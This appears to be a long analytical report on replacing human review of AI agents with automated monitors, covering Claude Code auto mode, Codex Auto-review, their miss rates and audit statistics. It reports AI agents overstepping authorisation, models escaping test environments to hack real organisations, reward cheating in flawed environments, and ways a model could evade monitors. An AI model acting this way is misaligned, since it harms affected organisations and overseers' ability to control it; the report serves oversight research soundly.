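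Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that its remote staff give the car advice, which it can accept or reject, rather than drive it. A trained employee could move a blocked car at up to 2 mph, but Waymo said it had used this tool only in training. Both companies therefore still rely on people after removing them from the car. To compare their supervision, one would need to know how often each fleet calls for help and how often the help prevents a crash.

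### Shorter safety tests at OpenAI

AI developers test their models before release and supervise what they do afterwards. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 but sometimes less than a week for newer models, a change one tester called reckless.

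Shorter testing periods don't necessarily mean less checking, since automated tests can cover in an afternoon what once took people weeks, and a small update to a known model may need fewer new tests. But *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) relates a newspaper report, citing eight people familiar with the matter, that testing had also become less thorough and had fewer resources. A clean result from fewer tests supports a weaker claim about the model.

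Anonymous insiders, who may know only part of the process, link the shorter tests to competition with Google, Meta and xAI. When a journalist asked about the report, an OpenAI spokesperson referred to the company's newly updated Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. A policy can set out what a company intends to test, but not how thoroughly its staff tested a particular model. OpenAI could have answered the insiders better by publishing how many hours people spent testing each model and what they found.

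### A pause that depends on rivals

Anthropic has been more explicit about competition. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under earlier versions of its safety policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The version that took effect in February 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), makes delay depend partly on other companies.

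An appendix describes two situations in which Anthropic would delay a highly capable model. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If all its close competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies when a rival with weak safeguards is close behind. In the two-firm game, that rival has already cut its audits, and a firm that keeps its own earns 5.

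Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem, not a finding that its models had become safer. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and responsible ones would lose the ability to do safety research. Semafor quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

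The argument has some force. Suppose two companies share a market equally, and human review catches half of the errors at one and none at the other. Across the market, review catches a quarter of all errors. If the careful company pauses and its customers switch to its rival, review catches none. This gives the careful company a reason to stay in business, but it doesn't justify reviewing less. Anthropic says it will carry out its own safety plans whatever others do, and it has reserved its more ambitious recommendations for the industry as a whole.

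A conditional promise can also encourage rivals to keep their safeguards, as in the repeated version of the game, but only if each company can see what the others are doing. Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies. It now plans to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, sometimes with outside review. These reports would help rivals judge Anthropic, but not the reverse. Anthropic's July 2026 version still had an appendix on competitors.

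### The pauses of August 2026

Both companies then stopped some work despite competing with each other. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services (Fortune, 2026). For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it wrote that tighter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It held back a larger training run until 28 August and delayed parts of the development and release of Astra, a model with advanced hacking abilities, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

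Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes similar steps. After its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic paused external tests of this kind on unreleased models. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Nolan (2026) described Anthropic as the second of the leading AI labs to reveal such a pause.

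These pauses delayed both companies, but they don't show that either would accept a disadvantage to keep its checks. A serious incident raises the L in the game because regulators, customers and insurers start asking what went wrong, so even a company that cared only about profit might pause. Companies that pause in the same weeks also lose little ground to each other. Most of the work had resumed by the end of August, and OpenAI kept working on its customer products throughout.

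OpenAI's decision to slow Astra is somewhat better evidence of restraint. The company announced on 7 August that it was slowing the model because tests suggested it might be dangerously good at hacking. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this might be the first time a leading lab had committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns. But the attack had happened only weeks earlier, and a second incident with a more capable model would have been very damaging to the company.

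Anthropic had also slowed down before the July incidents, though no public incident had forced it to. By spring 2026 it was producing training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise, faster than it could vet them. Automated checks flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to decide each case. In April the company froze changes to these environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of those in use. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features.

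Even so, Anthropic had its own reasons to act. A model trained in faulty environments learns to cheat on its tasks, which makes it a worse product, and weak security could let someone steal the model. The company also disclosed these measures only on 31 August, when its safety was already under scrutiny. The freeze did not solve the problem of human review. Anthropic later found that reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training too long.

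Accepting a lasting burden may be a better test of a company's restraint than a short pause. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. A rival with the same computers and no monitoring could run a fifth more of that activity, so OpenAI will have a reason to reduce monitoring once the July attack is no longer news. The company also expects its staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. This makes stopping the default, whereas patent examiners who run out of time tend to approve applications.

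Anthropic says it wants the industry to adopt, as soon as possible, a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate its pace. A firm in the two-firm game would want such a system because it could keep its checks without losing business. But a company near the front might also want one to slow rivals that are catching up.

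## Automated monitors in place of human reviewers

A company that fears losing time to its rivals can still check its agent without paying people to do all of the checking. It can use an automated monitor, a model or classifier that checks an agent's actions in place of a person or alongside one. Many software teams already let AI tools review finished code. Monitors for coding agents go further, because they can block an action before it takes effect.

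### How Claude Code's auto mode works

In manual mode, Claude Code stops and asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second model makes most of these decisions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* sets out the steps:

1. Actions that only read or search run without a check. So do actions that the user's own settings allow, but auto mode ignores settings broad enough to let any code run.
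2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check, because developers can inspect and undo them later with version control, which keeps a history of changes.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including commands, web requests and edits outside the project. A fast first stage answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower second stage reasons about the case and decides.
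4. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If nobody is there to ask, it stops.

The classifier applies more than twenty rules against actions such as destroying data, sending it to outsiders or changing other people's things. It also checks each action against what the user authorised. For instance, a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a whole batch of them.

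Anthropic first designed the classifier to receive the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or anything the agent had read. This prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to make a bad decision, and keeps hostile text on a web page from reaching it. But it also leaves the classifier without some facts. If a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't look up whose job that is. Anthropic has since given it some more context, such as whether a code repository is public.

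### From preview to default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview for one business plan and recommended using it in isolated environments. An administrator had to approve auto mode first, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026).

On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on several plans, including Pro, Max and Team. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) reported that it stayed optional for Enterprise and cloud customers so that their administrators could evaluate it. Auto mode later became the default on every plan for sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor, starting with version 2.1.283, according to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration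 for US health-privacy law still start in manual mode. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans the following week.

In about seven months, the feature went from opt-in to opt-out for administrators. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Auto-review in OpenAI's Codex

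OpenAI released a similar feature, Auto-review, for its coding agent Codex in April 2026. Codex runs in a sandbox that limits which files and networks it can reach, and actions within those limits run without review. When Codex requests an action outside them, Auto-review sends the request to a separate reviewer agent instead of a person. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the limits stay the same.

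OpenAI's reviewer has access to more information than Anthropic's classifier did at first. It can read the results of earlier actions and the agent's visible messages, though not its hidden reasoning, and it can look up missing facts. This should make it easier to check who owns job abc123, but hostile text in the action results can also reach the reviewer. After a refusal, the agent must find a safer method or ask the user. Codex interrupts the task after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user can override one refusal for one retry, but the reviewer examines the retry too.

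Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe how automated review changed human involvement at OpenAI. In their illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 crossed the sandbox boundary. The automated reviewer approved 713 of these and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found another way, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

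| Who reviewed the action | Manual approval | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 720 | 3 |
| Only the reviewer agent | 0 | 717 |
| Nobody | 9,280 | 9,280 |

The human audit rate falls from 7.2% of actions to 0.03%. The share of actions that neither a human nor a monitor reviews doesn't change, because the sandbox already determines that share.

### Evidence from the developers

In March, Anthropic's engineers published error rates for the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. On 10,000 real actions at Anthropic, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The 52 cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they leave out any overreach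 that nobody noticed. The classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

The second stage spares users many interruptions but lets more harm through. The fast first stage alone would block 8.5% of harmless actions and miss 6.6% of overreaching ones. Adding the second stage cut false alarms about twentyfold but raised misses to 17%. The two-stage design may still be safer, since people who are constantly interrupted tend to switch the checks off, but its higher miss rate is partly the result of making the system more convenient.

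In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but mistaken something the user said for permission. A user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request), for instance, hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the code's shared history.

#### Flagged sessions

In August, Anthropic added evidence from customers' work in May and June. It had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

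Flagged sessions are a selected sample, so these percentages don't give the rate of harm in all sessions. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto-mode sessions. The flagged manual sessions would include 63 with serious harm and the flagged auto-mode sessions 72, even though the percentage is lower in auto mode. Anthropic didn't report how many sessions of each kind it had flagged.

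Users had also chosen their mode, and they may have chosen manual approval for riskier tasks. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories for Anthropic, describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who leaves auto mode when he works on production systems. If many users do this, manual sessions will contain more serious harm even if people review well. Differences in session length could hide some of auto mode's advantage, though. In auto mode, Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, so a session may include more actions that could go wrong.

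#### Tests with outside firms

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which used them to strengthen the classifier. Apollo then tested again with attacks Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The new version caught about half of the unseen attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The improvement seems to extend beyond the examples Anthropic received. However, Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use.

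Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test attacks that hide instructions in material an agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models with no monitor, so nearly all of the difference comes from the models. Without Auto-review, 19.03% of attacks succeeded against the OpenAI model, so Auto-review stopped more than two thirds of those that would otherwise have worked. Willison wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic's result but wanted more independent confirmation.

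OpenAI's evidence for Auto-review comes from its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review refused 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overreached. Anthropic's classifier caught 83% of the 52 real cases, but these rates don't show which system is better because the two companies used different cases.

### An independent test with ambiguous requests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode without Anthropic's involvement. The team, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich, wrote AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests for Claude Code to do routine maintenance, such as deleting old files, cancelling computing jobs or restarting services. The requests vary in how vaguely they name the target, how many things they might cover and how much damage a mistake would do. Fixed rules determine which targets the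 user has authorised in each request.

The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 affected a target the user had not authorised, and auto mode let 115 of those 142 through, a miss rate of 81.0%.

| | Classifier judged the action | File edits that skipped the classifier | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised, blocked | 27 | 0 | 27 |
| Unauthorised, allowed | 64 | 51 | 115 |
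| Authorised, blocked | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| Authorised, allowed | 47 | 42 | 89 |
| Total | 160 | 93 | 253 |

Effective coverage works the same way for a monitor as for human review. The classifier checked 64% of the unauthorised actions and caught 30% of those, or 19% of the total. The 93 file edits, 36.8% of all actions, skipped the classifier because auto mode allows edits inside the project folder. That exemption suits source code, which a developer will probably read later. But in the test, some of the files recorded running jobs and stored data, so editing them had immediate consequences.

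Closing this gap alone would not have helped much. If the classifier had also judged the file edits and caught 30% of the unauthorised ones, auto mode would still have missed 70% overall. The larger problem is that the classifier often failed to distinguish an authorised target from a similar one belonging to someone else, as one would expect of a monitor that has no access to what the agent has read.

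The 81% figure doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets next to each other, while Anthropic's cases came from everyday work. Ji and colleagues also used a single agent model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in simulated environments, and Anthropic has changed the classifier since their April test. A Claude model judged the individual actions, although a person who rechecked 50 of them agreed with it on 44.

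The test also had no human reviewers, so it can't show whether a person who saw the same commands would have done better. It does show that a monitor's detection rate depends heavily on the kind of error, which means a company can't assume that a published rate applies to its own work.

### The case for replacing people

Fatigue and boredom don't affect a monitor, as the classifier's steady results in the experiment with 1,053 testers showed. A monitor can also check commands overnight, when an agent might otherwise run unchecked or wait until someone wakes up. A company can test a new version of a monitor on thousands of old cases before using it, which it can't do with a new employee.

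The fairest comparison for a monitor is what people do in practice, and many had already stopped reviewing. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had set rules that let some commands run without a prompt. Anthropic counted 5% who allowed every command, and another 43% whose rules were almost as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. OpenAI also found employees who had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets almost any program run. For all these users, a monitor checks commands that they no longer review.

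If people see prompts in three quarters of sessions and catch 13.6% of the dangerous commands in those sessions, as the testers did, they catch about 10% across all sessions. A monitor that checks every session is better if it catches more than 10%, even if it misses most dangerous commands.

Fewer prompts may also improve the human review that remains. Someone who gets three requests instead of 720 has time to understand each one, and each comes with a reason for concern. Staff Vorwerck interviewed had kept human review for particular kinds of work. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, reads the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. Garner Health's platform manager doesn't let auto mode approve emails or chat messages. Anthropic chose these customers to promote the feature, so they may be more careful than most. Still, they show that a company can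 use a monitor for routine actions and keep human review elsewhere.

These arguments are strong where the alternative is an inattentive reviewer or none, but weaker where the monitor would replace an attentive one. Anthropic wrote in March that for someone who carefully approves every action by hand, auto mode was "arguably a regression". Someone who catches 95% of dangerous actions should not be replaced by a classifier that catches 83%, unless the time saved is worth the additional harm. A company therefore needs to know its own reviewers' detection rate to tell whether a monitor is an improvement.

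### When monitors share blind spots

Some companies will keep a second check, and how much it adds depends on whether it misses the same errors. If two checks each miss 10% of errors independently, both miss only 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%. If they miss exactly the same errors, the second check adds nothing and 10% still escape. In between, the share that both miss is

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m),

where m is the miss rate of each check and ρ is the correlation between their misses. With m at 10% and ρ at 0.5, 5.5% of errors escape, more than five times as many as with independent checks.

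A monitor built on a model related to the agent may well miss the agent's mistakes, because both may have learned the same false belief from similar training data. If the agent wrongly thinks that a database contains only test records, a related model may think so too. By default, Claude Code's classifier runs on Claude Sonnet 5, while the agent runs on Sonnet 5 or another Claude model. Codex's reviewer is also an OpenAI model. In the test by Ji and colleagues, the agent ran on Sonnet 4.6, and so did the classifier, according to Anthropic's description in March. They didn't test a classifier from another developer, so it isn't clear how many of the misses occurred because the classifier and agent used the same model.

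Tests with invented errors can hide blind spots that a monitor shares with the agent it checks. An agent that notices a mistake usually doesn't make it, so the errors that reach a monitor in real use are mostly ones the agent failed to recognise. A related monitor may catch 95% of invented errors but far fewer of the agent's own. Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of real overreaching actions and 5.7% of invented data leaks, but these were different kinds of error, so the difference can't be attributed to shared blind spots alone.

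Related models can still catch many of each other's errors because they have different jobs. Trębacz and colleagues point out that an agent under pressure to finish its task may treat an approval requirement as another obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether the action is acceptable. At Anthropic, auto mode's classifier didn't need different training from Claude to block its attempt to kill processes on about 2,000 machine groups, which could have ended training runs on hundreds of processors.

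A company can reduce the overlap by using a monitor from another developer. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a study of approval systems for coding agents, ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier, so this is technically possible. But models from different developers can also make the same mistakes. So can people and classifiers, as the overlap in Anthropic's experiment with testers suggested. To find out how much a second check adds, a company has to run both checks on the same real errors and count how many both miss.

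### Misses that nobody sees

A monitor records what it blocks, so user complaints soon reveal mistaken blocks, but mistaken approvals look the same as correct ones until the harm appears.

Suppose a monitor checks all 100,000 actions that an agent takes in a month, and 100 of them are harmful. At the error rates that Anthropic reported in March, the monitor would block 83 harmful actions and about 400 harmless ones. It would allow roughly 99,500 actions, including the other 17 harmful ones. A person auditing allowed actions at random would need to check about 5,900 on average to find one harmful action, which would take about 195 hours at two minutes each.

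Without such audits, a company can easily misread the monitor's record. If a new version of the agent makes errors that are harder to recognise and the monitor's miss rate doubles to 34%, total blocks fall from about 483 to 466, while the number of harmful actions that get through rises from 17 to 34. A manager might not notice the drop in blocks, or might take it as a sign that the agent has become safer.

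Auditors can search more efficiently if they can see each stage's decisions. In the example, the fast first stage flags about 10 of the 17 missed actions, but the second stage clears them. These 10 are among about 8,100 cleared actions, so an auditor who samples this group has to check about 780 to find one, instead of 5,900. The remaining seven pass both stages, so the company also needs to sample actions that neither stage flagged. It can also test the monitor by placing known errors (seeded test items) in the queue.

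Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model that hides its intentions could also cause harm undetected, either by acting within the sandbox, which Auto-review does not monitor, or by making a harmful request look harmless. They recommend other kinds of monitoring for this.

### When "100% reviewed" means no human review

A company that replaces its reviewers with a monitor can truthfully report that it reviews everything. A company with the figures in OpenAI's snapshot could say that it reviews 100% of the actions that cross the sandbox boundary, that a monitor reviews 7.2% of all actions, or that a person reviews 0.03%. All three describe the same system, but only the last is its human audit rate.

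A review rate of 100% doesn't show how many errors the reviewer catches. OpenAI has written that an automated reviewer checks every pull request in the company. It says it accepted a somewhat lower detection rate for its code reviewer because engineers ignore a tool that raises too many false alarms. That is a sensible choice when the tool assists human reviewers. But if people stop reviewing because the tool has already checked everything, no one checks for the errors it misses.

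Even when people audit few of an AI's actions, a developer may still read every line of the finished code. That review protects against faulty code but comes too late to stop a command that deletes a database. A company therefore needs separate audit rates for actions and finished work, as it does for plans and commands.

### Announced and quiet substitution

Replacing human reviewers with an automated monitor lowers the human audit rate without any new evidence about how often the agent makes mistakes. The change can still be justified by evidence that the monitor catches more errors than the reviewers did. But customers, auditors and managers can examine that evidence only if they know that a model now does the reviewing. If the change isn't announced, the description of the process stays the same even though people no longer do the work.

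Anthropic announced its change. It published test results a week before the August switch, promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing their default, and shows users a notice the first time a session starts in auto mode by default. Even so, in the November blog post *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules*, software developer Ganglani (2026) calls the extension to every plan a quiet change that almost nobody noticed. He offers no survey, and "quiet" seems unfair to Anthropic, but people who rely on the old process can still miss a public change.

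Suppose a software company has promised its customers that an engineer approves every command that changes its systems. An engineer then installs an update that replaces human approval with an automated monitor, sees Anthropic's notice of the change once and carries on working. The promise is now false, though nobody at the company decided to break it, and the customers have not been told.

Public reference works can also become outdated. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents the safety features of AI agents, recorded that Claude Code needs explicit approval to edit files or run commands. Six months after the index appeared, most individual plans no longer required this approval by default. Someone who used the index to assess a supplier in September would have overestimated how much human review took place.

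To make a substitution visible, a deployer would have to disclose:

- what share of actions a person reviews, what share only a monitor reviews and what share nobody reviews, with separate figures for finished work;
- when these shares changed, who approved the change and whether cost was a reason for it;
- which model the monitor uses, which version, and whether the same developer made the agent;
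- how many errors and harmless actions the monitor blocked in tests, what the test cases were, who ran the tests and how human reviewers did on the same cases;
- which actions skip the monitor, and what happens if it fails or returns no decision;
- how many of the actions it allowed people have audited, and what they found;
- who can switch the monitor off or override it, and how often they do.

An attacker would learn little if a company published the share of actions that people review and the date when that share changed. A precise list of the actions that skip a monitor could help attackers, so the company can reasonably give that list only to its auditors and large customers.

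The refund shop from the first section could write a short statement: "Since 1 May, a model from the same developer as our refund agent has checked all 1,000 weekly refunds in place of our employee. It caught 45 of 50 test errors, and our employee had caught 25 of the same 50. An employee still reads 20 refunds a week, chosen at random from those the model approves. The change saves about 33 hours of work a week." Customers could then see that the human audit rate is 2% and ask what the weekly human checks have found.

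## How a cost cut can pass for earned trust

What the refund shop's weekly checks find depends on the shop as well as on the agent. The number of errors that reviewers can expect to find is

errors found = actions × audit rate × detection rate × error rate.

Only the error rate measures how well the agent works. A company that audits less, or less carefully, will find fewer errors even if the agent hasn't changed, and its managers can easily mistake the drop for an improvement.

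### Fewer audits, fewer errors found

Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions a month and gets 500 of them (0.5%) wrong. To save money, the company cuts its audit rate from 10% to 2%. It also gives reviewers less time for each action, so they catch only 40% of the errors in the actions they review, down from 80%.

| | Before the cut | After the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Actions audited | 10,000 | 2,000 |
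| Errors found | 40 | 4 |
| Errors found per 1,000 audits | 4 | 2 |
| Errors nobody found | 460 | 496 |

Reported errors fall by 90%, while the number that nobody finds rises by 8%.

The cut may still have been sensible. If reviewers need five minutes on average to find an error, Lijo's search curve implies that catching 80% of errors takes about 8 minutes per audit and catching 40% takes about 2.6. The cut then reduces the reviewers' work from about 1,340 hours a month to 85, and they find 36 fewer errors. Finding those 36 errors would have taken about 35 hours of review each, which is worthwhile only if errors are expensive. Concluding that the agent has become ten times better would still be a mistake.

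Dividing the errors found by the number of audits corrects for the audit rate, but not for less careful review. Suppose the company allows a further cut once reviewers correct fewer than 3 in every 1,000 actions they audit. They corrected 4 per 1,000 before the cut and correct 2 afterwards, so the agent now passes the test. The company made the cut to save money, but the resulting drop in corrections appears to justify another.

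A lighter workload could also make reviewers more attentive. If their detection rate rose to 90%, they would find 9 errors among the 2,000 audited actions. Errors found per audit would rise slightly, but a manager who looks only at the monthly total would still see it fall by more than three quarters.

Small counts also make it harder to notice when an agent gets worse. If the error rate doubles to 1%, reviewers under the old arrangement would find about 80 errors a month instead of 40, and a manager would almost certainly notice. After the cut, reviewers would expect to find 8 instead of 4. In about one month in ten, they would find 4 or fewer by chance, so the report could look normal even though the error rate had doubled.

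### Clean audits by reviewers who miss errors

If reviewers catch only a share d of the errors they see, the chance that k audits find nothing is (1 − d × q)^k, where q is the agent's error rate. The 3/k rule then limits d × q rather than q, so the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about

3 / (k × d).

With a detection rate of 30%, 300 clean audits support only the claim that fewer than 3.3% of actions are wrong.

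| Detection rate | Upper limit after 300 clean audits | Clean audits needed to claim "below 1%" |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 300 |
| 80% | 1.25% | 375 |
| 30% | 3.3% | 1,000 |
| 13.6% | 7.4% | 2,200 |
| 5% | 20% | 6,000 |

The last two rows use the detection rates of Anthropic's testers, over the whole experiment and after 50 or more prompts. Those testers had nothing at stake, so a company shouldn't assume that its own reviewers do as badly. But it shouldn't assume a 100% detection rate either, and most companies have never measured theirs. A reviewer who approves everything will produce a perfect record for any agent, so more audits by that reviewer add no evidence.

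An average detection rate can also hide how rarely reviewers catch subtle errors. If they catch 80% of obvious errors and 10% of subtle ones, 300 clean audits put an upper limit of 1.25% on the share of actions with obvious errors, but a limit of 10% on the share with subtle ones. A small test of the reviewers also leaves their detection rate very uncertain. If they catch 9 of 30 known errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 15%, which would raise the upper limit on the error rate from 3.3% to 6.7%.

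### Removing checkpoints above 95% approval

Some companies judge a checkpoint by how often the reviewer approves. In *The agentic enterprise*, Chen calls a checkpoint "confirmation theater" if reviewers approve at least 95% of an agent's outputs, and advises companies to remove it or replace it with spot-checks. Chen works for Board of Innovation, a consultancy that helps companies introduce agents. In every sales organisation the consultancy has worked with, reviewers approved more than 95% of routine outputs such as customer records, and Chen concludes that the reviewers weren't catching errors.

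A reliable agent and an inattentive reviewer can produce the same approval rate. If reviewers never reject correct work, all three teams in the table approve 96% of outputs.

| Agent's error rate | Detection rate | Errors caught per 1,000 outputs | Errors approved per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 40 | 10 |
| 20% | 20% | 40 | 160 |
| 40% | 10% | 40 | 360 |

An agent that gets 40% of its work wrong would therefore pass Chen's test. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* puts the approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts at 93%, and Anthropic reported 97% in August. If the two figures cover similar users and prompts, the approval rate rose from below Chen's threshold to above it. The agent may have improved, or its users may have become less attentive, and the approval rate can't distinguish between the two.

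The approval rate is still useful for deciding whether a checkpoint saves more time than it takes. In all three rows, reviewers catch 40 errors per 1,000 outputs. If each review takes two minutes, they spend 50 minutes for every error they catch, so the checkpoint is worth keeping if catching an error saves more than that. At an approval rate of exactly 95%, they spend 40 minutes per error. Chen's threshold therefore suits errors that take roughly 40 minutes longer to fix later than at the checkpoint. If catching an error saves only 20 minutes, the company should remove the checkpoint once approvals exceed 90%. If it saves 590 minutes, the checkpoint is worth keeping until approvals exceed 99.7%.

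The advice is therefore sound for mistakes that are easy to fix and that someone will notice anyway. A salesperson who finds a wrong entry in a customer's record can correct it in two minutes, so reviewing every entry wastes time. Chen advises companies to keep human review wherever a mistake could lose a client or expose sensitive data.

A company can also be right to remove a checkpoint because the reviewer has stopped paying attention. A reviewer who glances at every output and catches 4% of errors catches as many, on average, as one who carefully reads a random 5% of outputs and finds 80% of the errors in them. The careful sample takes less time if each reading lasts less than twenty times as long as a glance, and it gives a far better estimate of the agent's error rate. But the company should record that it replaced a check that wasn't working. If it cites the 96% approval rate as proof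 of the agent's reliability, a sensible cost cut will look like a decision based on trust the agent had earned.

Chen also suggests that companies set an end date for every checkpoint when they create it. This is useful if someone has to review the evidence when the date arrives. If the checkpoint ends automatically, the company has decided to cut it before seeing any evidence.

### Experienced users who approve less and interrupt more

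People who stop approving an AI agent's individual actions may still be supervising it. The best evidence for this is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which analysed how people use Claude Code and Anthropic's other services. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this share had risen to more than 40%.

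Users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and experienced users did so in about 9%. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. If experience had only made people careless, the rate should have fallen. Anthropic concludes that experienced users change how they supervise, letting the agent work, watching what it does and stepping in when something goes wrong.

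Anthropic's staff also seemed to get better results with less intervention. Between August and December 2025, the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic argues from this evidence that requiring people to approve every action would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer. It adds that only 0.8% of the actions in its wider sample appeared irreversible, so a person who steps in late can usually still repair the damage.

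A developer who has used an agent 750 times may know which tasks need attention, and watching those tasks may well catch more problems than clicking "yes" a hundred times. This is a serious objection to treating every fall in the audit rate as a loss of oversight.

The interruption figures don't measure how many errors people catch, though. Anthropic grouped interruptions by reason and found that 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had already received enough help. If the same shares apply to experienced users, they stepped in with context or corrections in about 3% of turns.

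Part of the increase may also come from a change in how people object. Users who approve every action can refuse a bad one at the prompt, but once they switch the prompts off they have to interrupt instead, so interruptions can rise even if people object no more often. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that Claude Code's default settings start new users with manual approval. People who had bad experiences may have quit long before their 750th session, which would leave the more trusting users in the experienced group.

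The staff results have a similar weakness because Claude itself judged whether each task had succeeded, so a session with an unnoticed error could count as a success. The study covers one company's models, and the Claude Code data come overwhelmingly from software work, where people can test the results. Anthropic warns that the shift to monitoring may be slower or look different in fields where checking an output takes as much expertise as producing it.

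The longest turns grew steadily between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that its models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. But habituation would also produce a smooth rise. Choosing between the two explanations would require knowing what share of the agent's mistakes experienced users caught, which the study didn't measure.

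### Intrusions that nobody had noticed

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic learned that a record can look clean because nobody has checked it. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began searching its past cybersecurity tests for anything similar. In these tests, a model has to break into a simulated system and retrieve hidden information.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six past test runs, out of 141,006, in which Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The earliest intrusion dated from April. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

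Anthropic later acknowledged that, until then, it had generally checked its evaluations using only automated reviews of a sample of transcripts. This gap in its auditing was not the result of a cost cut. But anyone who had judged the models by known incidents would have seen a clean record for three months.

Reviewers who read a random 1% of the 141,006 runs would probably have missed all six intrusions, because their sample had only a 6% chance of including any of them. If they found none, they could have correctly concluded that fewer than about 0.2% of runs contained an intrusion (the actual share was about 0.004%), but they would not have known that one model had attacked a company and obtained several hundred rows of its data.

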